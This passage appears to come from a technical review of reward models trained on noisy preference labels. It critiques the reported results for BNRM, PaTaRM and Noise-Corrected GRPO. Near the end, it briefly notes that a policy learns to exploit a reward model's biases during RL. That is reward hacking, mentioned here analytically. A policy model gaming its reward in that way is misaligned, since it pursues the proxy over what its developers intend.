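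The runs without added noise at least show that BNRM helps on real labels. BNRM also relied less on length. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, its rewards had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. This matters because Wu found that reward models rely more on length as labels get noisier.

The evidence from policies is weaker than the paper claims. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that the average score rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the other. But the individual scores in the same table average 67.5% and 62.1% before training, so the actual gains were about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two thirds of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where the score rose from 33% to 72%.

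### What survives when half the labels are flipped

PaTaRM, Jian and colleagues' reward model, partly recovered during training with 50% of the labels flipped, even though the labels then contained no information about which response was better.

PaTaRM, a language model that writes its own grading criteria before it assesses a response, had most of its remaining accuracy before the noisy training began. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 78.3% on RewardBench after an initial round of fine-tuning, which mainly taught the format. The underlying Qwen3 8B scored 78.1% with no reward training. The ordinary reward model has a newly added scoring layer, so it can't predict preferences until it is trained on the labels, and at a 50% flip rate the labels carry no information about which response is better.

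A fairer comparison for PaTaRM is another language model that can already judge responses. Jian and colleagues trained one that reads both responses and picks the better one. Its accuracy started at 81.4%, but with half the labels flipped it fell to 53.0% after 32 steps and 49.9% by the end of training. Training on flipped labels can therefore remove a model's prior ability to judge responses, so something in PaTaRM's training must help to preserve it.

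PaTaRM's reward rule may explain this. PaTaRM scores each response several times. A score for the chosen response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and a score for the rejected response earns one if it is below the chosen response's average. In one version, the reward is 1.2 when the difference is at most 2 points and 1.4 when it is larger. If the label is random, a score above or below the other response's average earns the reward half the time, and a score equal to that average never does. Random labels therefore push the model to score the two responses clearly apart without favoring either order, and a model that already tends to rank them correctly may keep doing so.

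Jian and colleagues instead credit the averaging over several scores, which they compare to voting. Averaging reduces the randomness in the model's scores, but it can't correct a wrong label, because every score for a pair shares the same label.

At realistic flip rates, the advantage over other language-model judges disappears. With 20% of labels flipped, the model that compares two responses directly scored 87.2%, the same as its best score without flips. Starting from a capable language model seems to provide most of the protection against flipped labels at this rate, whichever loss is used.

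When trained on the same data with unaltered labels, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%) but lower on RM-Bench (70.3% to 78.7%). When each chose the best of eight responses from GPT-4o-mini, their AlpacaEval win rates were almost equal, at about 59.9%. With responses from the much weaker Qwen3 4B, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons and the ordinary model's won 14.7%, barely more than the 14.2% for a random choice. These differences are weak evidence about the effects of label noise, since PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score.

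### Correcting rewards during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and correct for its errors while training the policy. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025) does this by treating reward errors as random flips and estimating their rates.

The basic correction works like the unbiased loss. Suppose the reward should be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the reward model gives 1 to 10% of wrong answers and 0 to 30% of right ones. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 turns a 1 into 1.5 and a 0 into about −0.17. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong answers get an average of 0.

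This correction alone has no effect in standard GRPO, because normalizing rewards within each group cancels both the subtraction and the division. It can matter only if the algorithm changes that normalization or if error rates differ among responses to the same prompt.

The assumption that errors are random is also harder to defend at this stage. As the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases, the error rates change, so an estimate made before training soon becomes outdated.
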